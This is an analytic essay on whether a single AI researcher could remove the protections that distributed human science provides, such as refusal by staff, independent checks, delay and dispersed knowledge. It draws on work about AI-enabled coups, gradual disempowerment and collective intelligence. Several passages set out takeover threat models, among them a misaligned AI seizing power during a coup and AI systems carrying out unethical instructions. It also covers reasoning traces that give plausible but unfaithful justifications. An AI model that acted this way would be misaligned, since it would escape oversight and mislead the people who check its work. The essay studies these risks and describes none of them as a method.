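# Science as a community effort, and whether a single AI researcher would remove its safeguards

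## The argument from human scientists, and the objection that no scientist works alone

The argument from human scientists concerns the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Human scientists are very capable, and some have taken part in transformative research, meaning research that could greatly change the world's wealth, weapons or balance of power. Almost none of them have tried to seize power for themselves. Some people infer from this that an AI with the same research ability could be harmless too.

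A natural reply is that no scientist produces a transformative advance alone. In modern science, many people and institutions hold the knowledge, own the instruments, make the decisions and check the results. If developers built a single AI researcher, meaning one AI system (or many copies of it under one direction) that did work which now takes a research community, a well-behaved physicist might be the wrong comparison. But the scientific community is itself a system that does transformative research, and nobody thinks of it as an agent trying to take over the world.

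### The argument in steps

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, gave a popular version of the argument to the Financial Times. If the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, he said, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither (repeated in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). The podcaster Patel (2026) makes the same observation in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*: "The physicists are not running the world." *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an earlier Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because intelligence was a key to social dominance in our evolutionary history as primates.

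Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Human scientists have the ability to do transformative research.
2. Almost all of them use that ability without trying to seize power.
3. So the ability to do transformative research does not bring a drive to seize power along with it.
4. A research AI would have the same ability.
5. So a research AI could have that ability and be harmless.

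The word "could" in step 5 allows a modest reading of the argument as an existence proof. If even one mind combines great research ability with no wish to rule, then it is possible to have the first without the second. LeCun makes a stronger claim, that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". Human scientists would establish that claim only if humans were a fair sample of the minds that AI developers might produce, but humans share an evolutionary history, an upbringing among other people and a fear of prison, which those minds might lack. The modest version doesn't depend on humans being a fair sample, so it is more interesting to test.

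Even the modest version has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Einstein did not seize power, but it is hard to see how he could have. A theory of gravitation would have given a physicist of his standing no army or treasury, so even one who secretly wanted to rule would probably have gone on writing papers, and onlookers would have seen the same behavior. An observation that is about equally likely whether a hypothesis is true or false hardly shifts the odds on it. The record of physicists not seizing power is therefore decent evidence of how they behave in their actual position, but much weaker evidence of how the same people would behave with more power.

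Patel's explanation of power widens this gap, though he is making a different point. He holds that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from clever scheming. If so, physicists lack power because of their position in society, and their motives remain largely untested. Patel claims that training an AI to be good at valuable tasks such as coding is not strongly correlated with making it powerful. He does not deny that an AI could seek power.

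### The objection

No author seems to state the full objection as a reply to the argument from human scientists. The version here combines points that several writers have made, mostly for other purposes.

Part of the objection comes from François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library. He was arguing against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to design better AIs would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary, in which human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and individual brains work as modules of a much larger system. The University of Western Australia's February 2026 article *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* states more plainly that no scientist works alone, since discovery depends on shared methods, peer review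 and institutions.

Katja Grace comes closest to making the whole argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average ability in modern America who can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes mostly from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from the far better means of coordination he was born into. Grace applies the same reasoning to research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. She writes that expecting an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

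Grace was arguing that a few AI systems of roughly human ability would not rapidly take over the world. Her argument also applies to a question she was not discussing, whether scientists' good behaviour is evidence about AI, but so does its exception. She says the fruits of greater intelligence will probably not look like society-level accomplishments "unless it is a society-scale entity", and a single AI researcher is by definition such an entity.

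Together, these points show that the numbered argument changes meaning between steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is true of scientists collectively, while step 2 is about individual scientists. Nobody has observed a person who could carry out a whole transformative research programme but declined to exploit it, because very few people, if any, have had that ability. (Those who study discovery still debate how much a few exceptional people matter.) People have instead observed many contributors who each did part of the work. The argument therefore works for an AI that does one researcher's share, but not for an AI that does everyone's share, because steps 1 and 2 then describe different things.

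### Two opposite conclusions

The harmlessness of individual scientists tells us little about a single AI that can do the whole community's work, but this lack of evidence does not show that such an AI would be dangerous. The argument for danger needs the further claim that the AI would use the combined capability of a community to pursue some aim of its own or its owner's. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single agency, if from outside the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. On this reading, the scientific community has been safe to live alongside partly because it does not behave that way, since its members want different things and get in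 one another's way.

The same facts support a more comforting conclusion. If the scientific community produces transformative results without a unified goal, then a system without a unified goal can do transformative work. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who says that greater-than-human intelligences already exist all around us and drive science and technology forward in ways that individual humans cannot. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) go further in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* and treat the lack of a common aim as a strength. A community can divide the work between cautious researchers, who keep the body of knowledge reliable, and others who pursue unlikely ideas, whereas one investigator can hardly do both well. They argue that this mechanism does not depend on the community's members being human.

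The scientific community is therefore an existence proof at the right scale, which the original argument lacked. It shows that transformative research is possible without a unified goal, but leaves open whether anyone will build AI researchers that way. Some of the most dangerous work in science did have a unified goal. The Manhattan Project was a directed organisation with one product, even though the physics behind it had developed with little coordination.

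A system can also do harm without having a single goal. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained no power, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire. Patel uses the case to distinguish individual intelligence from national strength. It is also a reason not to take much comfort in the community's lack of a plan, since Britain's engineers were harmless as individuals and this did little to protect the places Britain outcompeted.

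It may be true both that the good behavior of human scientists is weak evidence about how a unified AI would behave and that a unified AI is only one way of doing the work. Which conclusion matters more depends on what AI developers build and on whether research has been safe because it was spread over many people.

### Four protections that distribution might give

Spreading research over many people could make it safer in at least four ways. Whether each has worked in practice is a historical question, and the four are easier to examine separately.

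- The need for cooperation: a large project fails unless many people agree to take part, and any of them may refuse or speak out. The Manhattan Project's directors needed most of the hundred thousand people whom AI Impacts mentions to keep turning up for work.
- Independent checks: someone whose errors and interests differ from the author's tests the result. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence of 1984 that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, a case that Singer and Garzino Demo recount, went against a settled view which an influential study of 1954 had helped to fix.
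- Delay between finding and use: time passes before others accept a result and build on it, and in that time people can notice a danger and respond. When Albert Michelson's experiment failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, many physicists (Michelson among them) kept the ether and looked for a reason why its effects stayed hidden, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* relates.
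- The dispersal of knowledge and equipment: no one person or group holds everything that a project needs. Rosalind Franklin had the X-ray data that constrained the structure of DNA, while James Watson and Francis Crick had the theoretical tools that turned those constraints into a double helix.

These protections guard against different things. The need for cooperation and the dispersal of knowledge and equipment hinder someone who means harm. Independent checks also catch honest mistakes, and they are useful even when there is no risk of catastrophe. As an essay in The Transmitter points out, authors have an incentive to make the largest claims they can, so someone else needs to check their work. Delay doesn't stop anyone, and it helps only if other people use the time. The ether case covers only the first part of the delay, the time before people believe a result. The time between belief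 and a working device can be much longer or much shorter.

All four also slow science down. The two ulcer studies were thirty years apart, and patients kept receiving the wrong treatment in the meantime. Anyone who builds an AI researcher to speed up science will want to remove much of what causes such delays.

Dispersed knowledge can also be held in places where nobody can read it. AI Impacts gives the example of a factory, which lets its owner benefit from its builders' intellectual work even if the owner could not explain that work and no description of it exists online. An AI that had read everything on the internet would still lack what people never wrote down. Grace guesses, however, that AI systems will easily beat humans at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another.

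### What "one AI" can mean

How many of these protections a single AI researcher would remove depends on which of three quite different things the words "one AI" describe.

The simplest case is a single running agent, meaning one process with one memory and one train of work. It needs no colleague's consent and depends on others only when it has to buy materials or use a laboratory. Grace's point about von Neumann applies most strongly here. Unless the agent is enormously faster or more able than a person, it can do only a small part of the work of a project of a hundred thousand people.

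A developer can run thousands of copies of the same trained model at once, limited mainly by computing power, and give each copy a different task. One reader who commented on Patel's essay argued that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer memories. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, imagined thousands of near-identical copies pursuing collective goals by means that humans might not detect. Copies would restore the numbers of a research community but not obviously its variety, because they share their training and so may share motives and mistakes. When several checkers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

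A toy calculation shows how much less protection the need for cooperation could give if all the participants decided alike. Suppose a project requires *n* participants, each of whom has a probability *p* of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for a hundred participants and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. If the participants are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99 per cent however many there are. In practice, people's decisions are far from independent, since employers select them and secrecy keeps many of them from knowing what they are working on. Copies also see different contexts, so they need not always decide alike. The real difference is therefore surely smaller than in this calculation, by an amount that remains to be measured.

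The third possibility is many different models under one owner. A firm might have one system propose experiments and another, with different training, look for errors. Separate training may make their errors less alike, so there could still be some independent checking. But the owner decides which objections count, holds all the knowledge and equipment, and can switch off a model that refuses, so the owner may be the one to worry about. This arrangement is close to the future Patel expects, in which automated firms outcompete everyone else through normal capitalist competition and no single AI outthinks the world.

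Yudkowsky's test in the MIRI reply, coherence as seen from outside, would treat a lone process, a crowd of copies and a mixed fleet of models alike whenever they behave as one agent. That seems right about the effects, but the test does not show how likely each is to behave as one agent, which depends a great deal on the differences between them.

### Three views

There are three views on these questions. The first is that an AI able to do a whole community's research would remove the protections that human science has, so the good record of human scientists offers little reassurance about it. The second is that many different AI systems will do advanced research, as many people do now, so much of the current distribution of work will survive. This view draws on the kind of evidence that Singer and Garzino Demo collect. The third is that safety depends on what a researcher wants and hardly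 at all on how many researchers there are. This fits a point of agreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), that a fully faithful imitation of a human researcher should be safe.

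## The view that one AI researcher would remove protections human science has

One argument for this view starts with staffing. Suppose a minister wants a new kind of weapon, and the research would take three thousand scientists, engineers and technicians. The minister has to recruit them, tell them enough to do their jobs and keep them for years. Some will turn the job down. Others may resign once they work out what it is for, and a few might go to a newspaper. Because they are hard to replace, the minister has a reason to choose aims that most of them can accept, even if none of them has the authority to cancel the project.

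Suppose one AI system can do the work of all three thousand. The minister writes instructions and no longer has to persuade the staff. Nobody can resign, and hardly anyone knows enough to warn outsiders. Whoever or whatever directs the AI determines what the project does. The argument requires fairly little of the AI, which need not be malicious or much cleverer than the people it replaces.

Staff can lose their influence well before they lose their jobs. A specialist can hold up a project only while the project cannot easily do without her. Once an AI could take over her work at modest cost, her threat to resign has little effect. But the protection that staff provide does not shrink in proportion to their number. If the AI does the work of 2,990 people and the remaining ten are irreplaceable and well informed, those ten can still stop the project. To judge how well a real project is protected,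 one would want to know which people it still needs and how much they know.

### The same argument about states

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about political power, holding that replacing human staff with AI removes a historical check on it. Someone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the administration, and those people could refuse. A small group whose AI systems could do the same work would need much less human help.

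Refusal has probably been a weaker check on research than on coups, because a technician who purifies a protein may have no idea what he is taking part in, while a soldier ordered to surround a parliament has a good idea. Replacing the technician with an AI would therefore remove less protection than replacing the soldier.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general version of this view. They describe two mechanisms that lead economies, cultures and states to serve human interests as well as they do. One is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The implicit one is that these systems need human labour and thought to function, so those who run them have a reason to keep people educated, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. They suspect that the implicit mechanism matters more in states, and they say it is easy to overlook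 because nobody has seen a society without it.

Kulveit and colleagues use security forces as an example. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people. A government cannot treat its police and army, or the population it recruits them from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both constraints, because AI systems that stay under control do not build independent power bases or "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Kulveit and colleagues think this is part of automation's appeal to governments that put control first.

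Their closest historical test is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so has less need of its citizens' taxes. Such states can become more independent of their citizens. This evidence is suggestive but partial, because rentier governments still depend on soldiers and clerks. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence that helped produce them.

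Kulveit and colleagues mention that an analogous argument could be made about research, but they don't develop it. Ethics committees and funding rules are explicit controls on research. The implicit control is that anyone who wants research done has to offer work that able people are willing to do. A single AI researcher could remove this implicit control even if every ethics committee stayed in place. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over, even before it does. In science, that would gradually leave fewer outsiders who could understand a warning.

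*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account, and points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That is a lot to assume about a whole society. The argument about research assumes less, since a single project could replace most of its staff while everything around it stayed much the same. The argument still requires AI good enough to replace them.

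### What training compresses

How developers make an AI determines whether it brings anything from the scientific community besides knowledge. A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The weights cannot hold all the text word for word, so training favours patterns that help predict many texts, such as how an assay works or what usually follows from a certain kind of measurement.

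In this sense training compresses the literature. The work of a great many people contributes to one file, which its owner can copy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be copied directly.

Published knowledge is a large part of what research needs. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task), Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that much of what an outstanding scientist does is put together what is already in the literature. He is responding to the complaint that AI merely does this. He cites AlphaFold and similar systems, which trained on widely available public data and overtook the best human scientists in work on proteins.

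A paper records what its researchers found and how, but training an AI on it does not give the AI their careers, their rivalries with other laboratories, or their ability to withhold their next result. Training also leaves out what people never wrote down, but these other omissions seem more important for safety.

A model's training text is likely to include codes of ethics, hostile reviews and histories of scientists who walked out, so it can produce a dissenter's arguments when a user asks for them. But a scientist's veto depends on others needing what she has and on her being able to withhold it. Once a model has absorbed a biologist's methods, the project may no longer need the biologist, and she would then lose her veto even if the model had a perfect record of her objections.

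Nielsen describes a recent case in which scientists used such leverage. Some had been working towards parts of "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules, which immune defences might fail to recognise. Many of them then helped publish a warning and publicly gave up the work. Their withdrawal presumably had more effect because few other people had their skills. A model trained on their papers would have learned both the earlier methods and the later warning, and how much weight it gave each would depend largely on its developer.

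### Whether the AI itself could refuse

One reply to the whole view is that the AI could supply the missing refusals, since developers can train a model to decline some requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. One passage, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

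Experiments on somewhat older models suggest that such training has to overcome a strong tendency to follow unethical instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people delegated tasks either to human agents or to language models. They did not always ask the machines to cheat more often than they asked other humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

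The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, a summary of the same research, lists the models as GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all well behind the systems of late 2026. Cheating on an experimental task is also very different from building a weapon. The results are decent evidence that AI does not automatically inherit human reluctance, but much weaker evidence about how a current model would respond to a monstrous research plan. The research also found that over 80 per cent of people cheated when they could set a machine a goal without spelling out rules for it. The director of an AI researcher would probably also set goals most of the time.

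Refusal by an AI could be stronger than refusal by staff in one respect. When many people decide independently, at least one is likely to refuse, but losing one person rarely stops a project. If copies of a model share a disposition to refuse, and recognise that the situation calls for it, they may all refuse, which would stop the work.

But this refusal has a single source. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the text at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce further training data. Whoever controls the training can try to change the scruples of every later copy at once, which no employer could do to three thousand people. A director may also be able to use a different model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others,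 who spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

A developer can also refuse to allow some uses of its model. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026 because the company would not allow it to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. In this case one company held the veto, and its customer penalised it for refusing. A government or firm that had trained its own model would not have needed another company's permission.

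### A person's aims and the AI's own

An AI researcher without human colleagues is dangerous because it could carry out a director's terrible plans or pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. A large human staff gives some protection against both. Employees might refuse to help a bad director, and those who see the work every day might notice an AI doing something nobody had asked for.

MIRI's *The Problem* focuses on an AI with its own goals. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Such a system would not need to employ human researchers, since it could build more computing clusters and run more copies of itself. MIRI thinks almost any long-term goal would lead it to seek resources and control. Others dispute this, but if MIRI is right, people would lose their bargaining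 power with the AI as well as with its owner.

Safeguards against an AI pursuing its own ends can make misuse by its owner worse, and vice versa. An AI that always obeyed its owner would have no ends of its own to worry about, but it would be ideal for a bad owner to misuse. One that sometimes refuses orders offers protection against misuse, but only by acting on its own judgement of which orders are legitimate. If training has left that judgement slightly wrong, the AI's independence becomes a danger.

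The dangers can also occur together. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to control it. The attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, to take power for itself. This seems right, and it also applies to a secret research programme. A director who shuts out people who might object also shuts out people who might notice that the AI is not following the plan.

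Kulveit and colleagues add that harm can occur without bad intent from anyone. Each AI system could follow its local instructions while institutions as a whole drifted away from what people want.

### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen thinks this debate gives too much weight to whether an AI is "rogue". He sees the underlying danger as the power that advanced AI confers, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. He says that he does not consider a rogue AI unlikely, and that misuse is not his only worry.

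Nielsen starts from the claim that deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves both good and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. An AI that is very good at finding out how the world works will therefore find dangerous things along with useful ones. Nielsen then asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that such a technology exists. If he is right, superintelligent AI might quickly find a recipe for ruin that human science would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

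Nielsen sees two consequences. People who find a robot takeover implausible tend to dismiss the danger altogether, although it does not depend on a takeover. And technical work that makes AI obedient may speed up its commercial development, and so bring dangerous capabilities closer, without making the world better able to withstand them. He reports a long exchange with an acquaintance he respects who thinks the hypothesis extremely unlikely, and says that neither of them can prove his case.

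In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a few people will have exceptional power, whereas Nielsen fears that a great many will, including members of apocalyptic cults that would otherwise have had to recruit their own scientists. The two worries can both be reasonable because each depends on a small group no longer needing others' help. They call for different policies, though, because spreading AI researchers widely would reduce any would-be dictator's advantage while increasing the number of people able to look for a recipe for ruin.

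### What an AI-run project would still need

The natural objection is that research takes more than thinking. An AI-run project still needs chips, electricity, laboratories, materials and often legal permission, most of which other people control. In the version of this objection that Nielsen calls the best sceptical response, society can control biological synthesis equipment, screen orders for viral sequences and rely on the police and intelligence agencies, even if such an AI exists and some people want to misuse it.

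One of Nielsen's own examples supports the objection. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said a very simple bomb was possible, and his published remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to obtain.

MIRI also concedes part of the objection. A civilisation that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. MIRI expects it to avoid some of this delay by planning more carefully and testing less, as the designers of space probes do. That would reduce the number of laboratory workers a project needs, though it is hard to say by how much.

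Defenders of the view can reply that most suppliers of these things would not know what they were for. An electricity company knows how much power a data centre draws but not what it is computing. A contract laboratory may see one experiment in a series of two hundred. If only informed people can refuse, and each has the 1 per cent chance of refusing used in the earlier toy calculation, a project with twenty informed people has an 82 per cent chance that nobody refuses. If those twenty are readier to object because they know more, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses falls to 36 per cent. A director who picks the twenty for loyalty would raise it again.

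This is a good reply, but it has two limits. First, secret projects run by humans, such as the Manhattan Project, have also hidden their purpose from most of their staff, so the number of informed people may fall by much less than the total number of staff. Second, some controls work without anyone knowing the project's purpose. For example, a company that checks DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences can block an order whatever the customer intends.

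The protection that physical needs provide also varies a lot by field. Nuclear weapons need material that few people can get, while biology probably has no bottleneck quite as tight. AI research needs little beyond chips and electricity, which a large AI developer already has. The objection is weakest in AI research because the developer would need help from very few outsiders.

Nielsen replies to the sceptics that institutions can cope only if AI improves slowly enough for them to adapt. MIRI, which is more pessimistic than most, still relies on physical inputs for its main proposal, which is that governments track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Inspectors there would take over part of the role of a project's own staff, but they would know much less about the work unless governments gave them the access and training to follow it.

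## The view that advanced AI research will be done by many systems, as human research is

Some people who study collective intelligence expect AI research to be done by many systems with different training, roles and perhaps owners, because they think hard intellectual work has nearly always happened that way. They doubt the assumption in the story of the minister that one AI system, under one direction, will do the work of thousands of researchers. If they are right, some of the protections of human science might survive automation, or developers might be able to rebuild them.

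### Intelligence as a social achievement

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make the broadest version of this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They think the familiar idea of a "singularity", in which a single mind improves itself until it outthinks everyone, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that each earlier jump in intelligence involved a new form of social organisation rather than a great improvement in individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge that no single person could have reconstructed. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

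Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the series. They think more powerful AI will come from combining many models and many people. Language models learn from a record of people communicating. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) can already split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and merge the results.

An agent that splits into copies, as in the last example, may still be a single AI researcher, with one owner and one goal. The history supports the claim that intelligence needs many interacting parts. But the safety argument depends on whether those parts will answer to many people or to one, as a Sumerian king's many scribes did, and the history provides much less evidence about that.

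In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, including Evans, question whether a large model is a mind. They compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a mass of detail to a summary people can act on. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and a model does something similar with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues think that talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from asking who owns the models and who gains from them.

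In March 2025, they allowed that future systems might be more like agents. Their description fits a model that answers questions better than it fits the research agents of 2026, which run experiments and choose what to try next. Their point about institutions still applies. Editors, peer review and financial regulators came to restrain print and markets because people made sustained efforts to create them. Having many AI researchers would not by itself create such checks.

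### Why a varied group may find what its best member misses

Singer and Garzino Demo base their argument on how discoveries are made. They think varied groups search more widely, settle on an answer later, and allow some members to be cautious while others are bold. They illustrate this last point with powered flight, which the evidence in the late nineteenth century suggested was hopeless. Most engineers were right to be cautious, but the community left room for the Wright brothers to pursue an unlikely approach.

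The claim about wider search rests largely on a 2004 result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their simulation, possible solutions to a problem lie at 2,000 positions around a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step sizes. A solver with steps of 2, 7 and 11 checks the position 2 ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 7 and 11, and stops when none of the three helps. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches across all starting positions. Teams work in relay, so each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can improve the solution. On average, teams of ten solvers picked at random reached values about two points higher than teams of the ten best solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

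Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Its main conditions are these:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- The problem is hard enough that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- The pool of solvers is very large, and the team is fairly large too.

Under these conditions, a randomly chosen team will almost certainly beat a team of the best individual solvers, because in a large enough pool the best individuals are all copies of the single best solver.

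Suppose, for example, that there are four designs for a drug, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100, and three solvers. The table gives the value each solver reaches from each starting design.

| Starting design | Solver X | Solver Y | Solver Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 75 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 93.75 | 68.75 | 81.25 |

X does best alone. Two copies of X still average 93.75, because the second gets stuck at 75 just as the first did. Y and Z are weaker, but together they reach 100 from every start, since Z brings the poor designs up to 75 and Y can improve on 75. X and Y together do equally well, so ability still helps. If Y also got stuck at 75, a team of any size that started there would stay there.

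The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the result in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She showed that the theorem needed an extra assumption, and argued that the repaired version is close to trivial. Its conditions more or less stipulate that the random team can get past every sticking point while the copies cannot. She thought the simulation illustrated the known value of randomness in search procedures and proved nothing about diversity among people. Singer replied in the 2019 paper *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues also found that the result is sensitive to how random the problem is, and advised against reading it too broadly.

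Thompson seems largely right about the theorem, and the four-design example shows how little it takes to satisfy it. Even an almost trivial theorem can help identify what to check, which here is whether different AI models get stuck in different places. How far the errors of current models coincide has to be measured. The theorem may also fit AI better than people, because copies of the best model are about the easiest research team for a developer to assemble, while nobody can staff a laboratory with copies of the best physicist.

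The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how sharing results affects a scientific community. In his model, first published in 2007, scientists choose repeatedly between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever looks better at the time, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If every scientist sees all the results, an unlucky early run can lead the whole community to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody finds out that the early results were misleading. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and a few scientists are likely to go on testing the new treatment until better results accumulate. A community with fewer connections reaches the truth more often but takes longer. Singer and Garzino Demo think roughly this happened with peptic ulcers, where small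 groups kept the bacterial hypothesis alive for decades.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a fully connected community has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly abandoning a true hypothesis. Four isolated groups would each have less data and might err more often, say 20 per cent of the time. But if their errors are independent, all four would abandon the hypothesis in only one case in 625. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later found that Zollman's effect appears mainly on hard questions, when the two options are close and each scientist has little data. Much of frontier research probably meets those conditions. Thousands of agents writing to one shared memory would be a fully connected community.

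### Debate inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, think that some individual models already supply this helpful variety internally. Reasoning models write out their work at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kim and colleagues argue that these traces resemble a conversation among people with different outlooks. Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote this study and rely on it in their own essay, so the two works are not independent support for each other.

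Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and similar subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary chat models. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search the traces for conversational behaviours. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, they found that questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in those of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and shifts of perspective about 21 points more often. The corresponding differences between QwQ-32B and its chat counterpart were 46 and 38 points.

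The judging model estimated the number of speakers in 1,196 human debates without speaker labels, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. So it can tell people apart in a transcript, but this does not establish that a reasoning trace contains multiple entities of any kind.

A second experiment tested cause and effect in a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights instead of 671 billion. Kim and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. The model also checked its work much more often, which accounts for part of the gain. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, so it isn't clear that this conversational habit helped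 the model much before the researchers strengthened it.

In a third experiment, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves without being trained to. Models first trained on example conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. The models in all three experiments are much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may reason differently.

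These experiments measure accuracy, and there is little reason to expect the same mechanism to provide much safety. What might be called voices in a trace share one set of weights and one owner. None of them can resign, withhold a skill or contact a newspaper. In one chemistry trace, the judging model identified a sceptical checker that kept re-examining assumptions. Such a checker would be just as useful to someone designing a chemical weapon, if the model agreed to work on the problem.

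Singer and Garzino Demo also doubt that internal critics are a good check on errors. If a model has a gap in its training data about some chemical interaction, the critics it simulates will generally share the gap. They do think that prompting copies of one model to reason as, say, an economist and a political theorist can widen a search. Both claims can be true, since a new point of view may suggest new ideas without being an independent check on them.

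Inner debate might help safety, because an objection that appears in a model's trace could alert an overseer to a dangerous plan. But the trace may not show what actually produced the answer. Singer and Garzino Demo cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models pushed towards a wrong answer wrote plausible reasoning to justify it. They argue that this isn't troubling, because scientists can't reliably report their own thinking either, and colleagues need only an explanation they can test. That is a fair answer for science, but it doesn't help an overseer who reads the trace to find out what the model is doing.

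### Dividing the work among bounded systems

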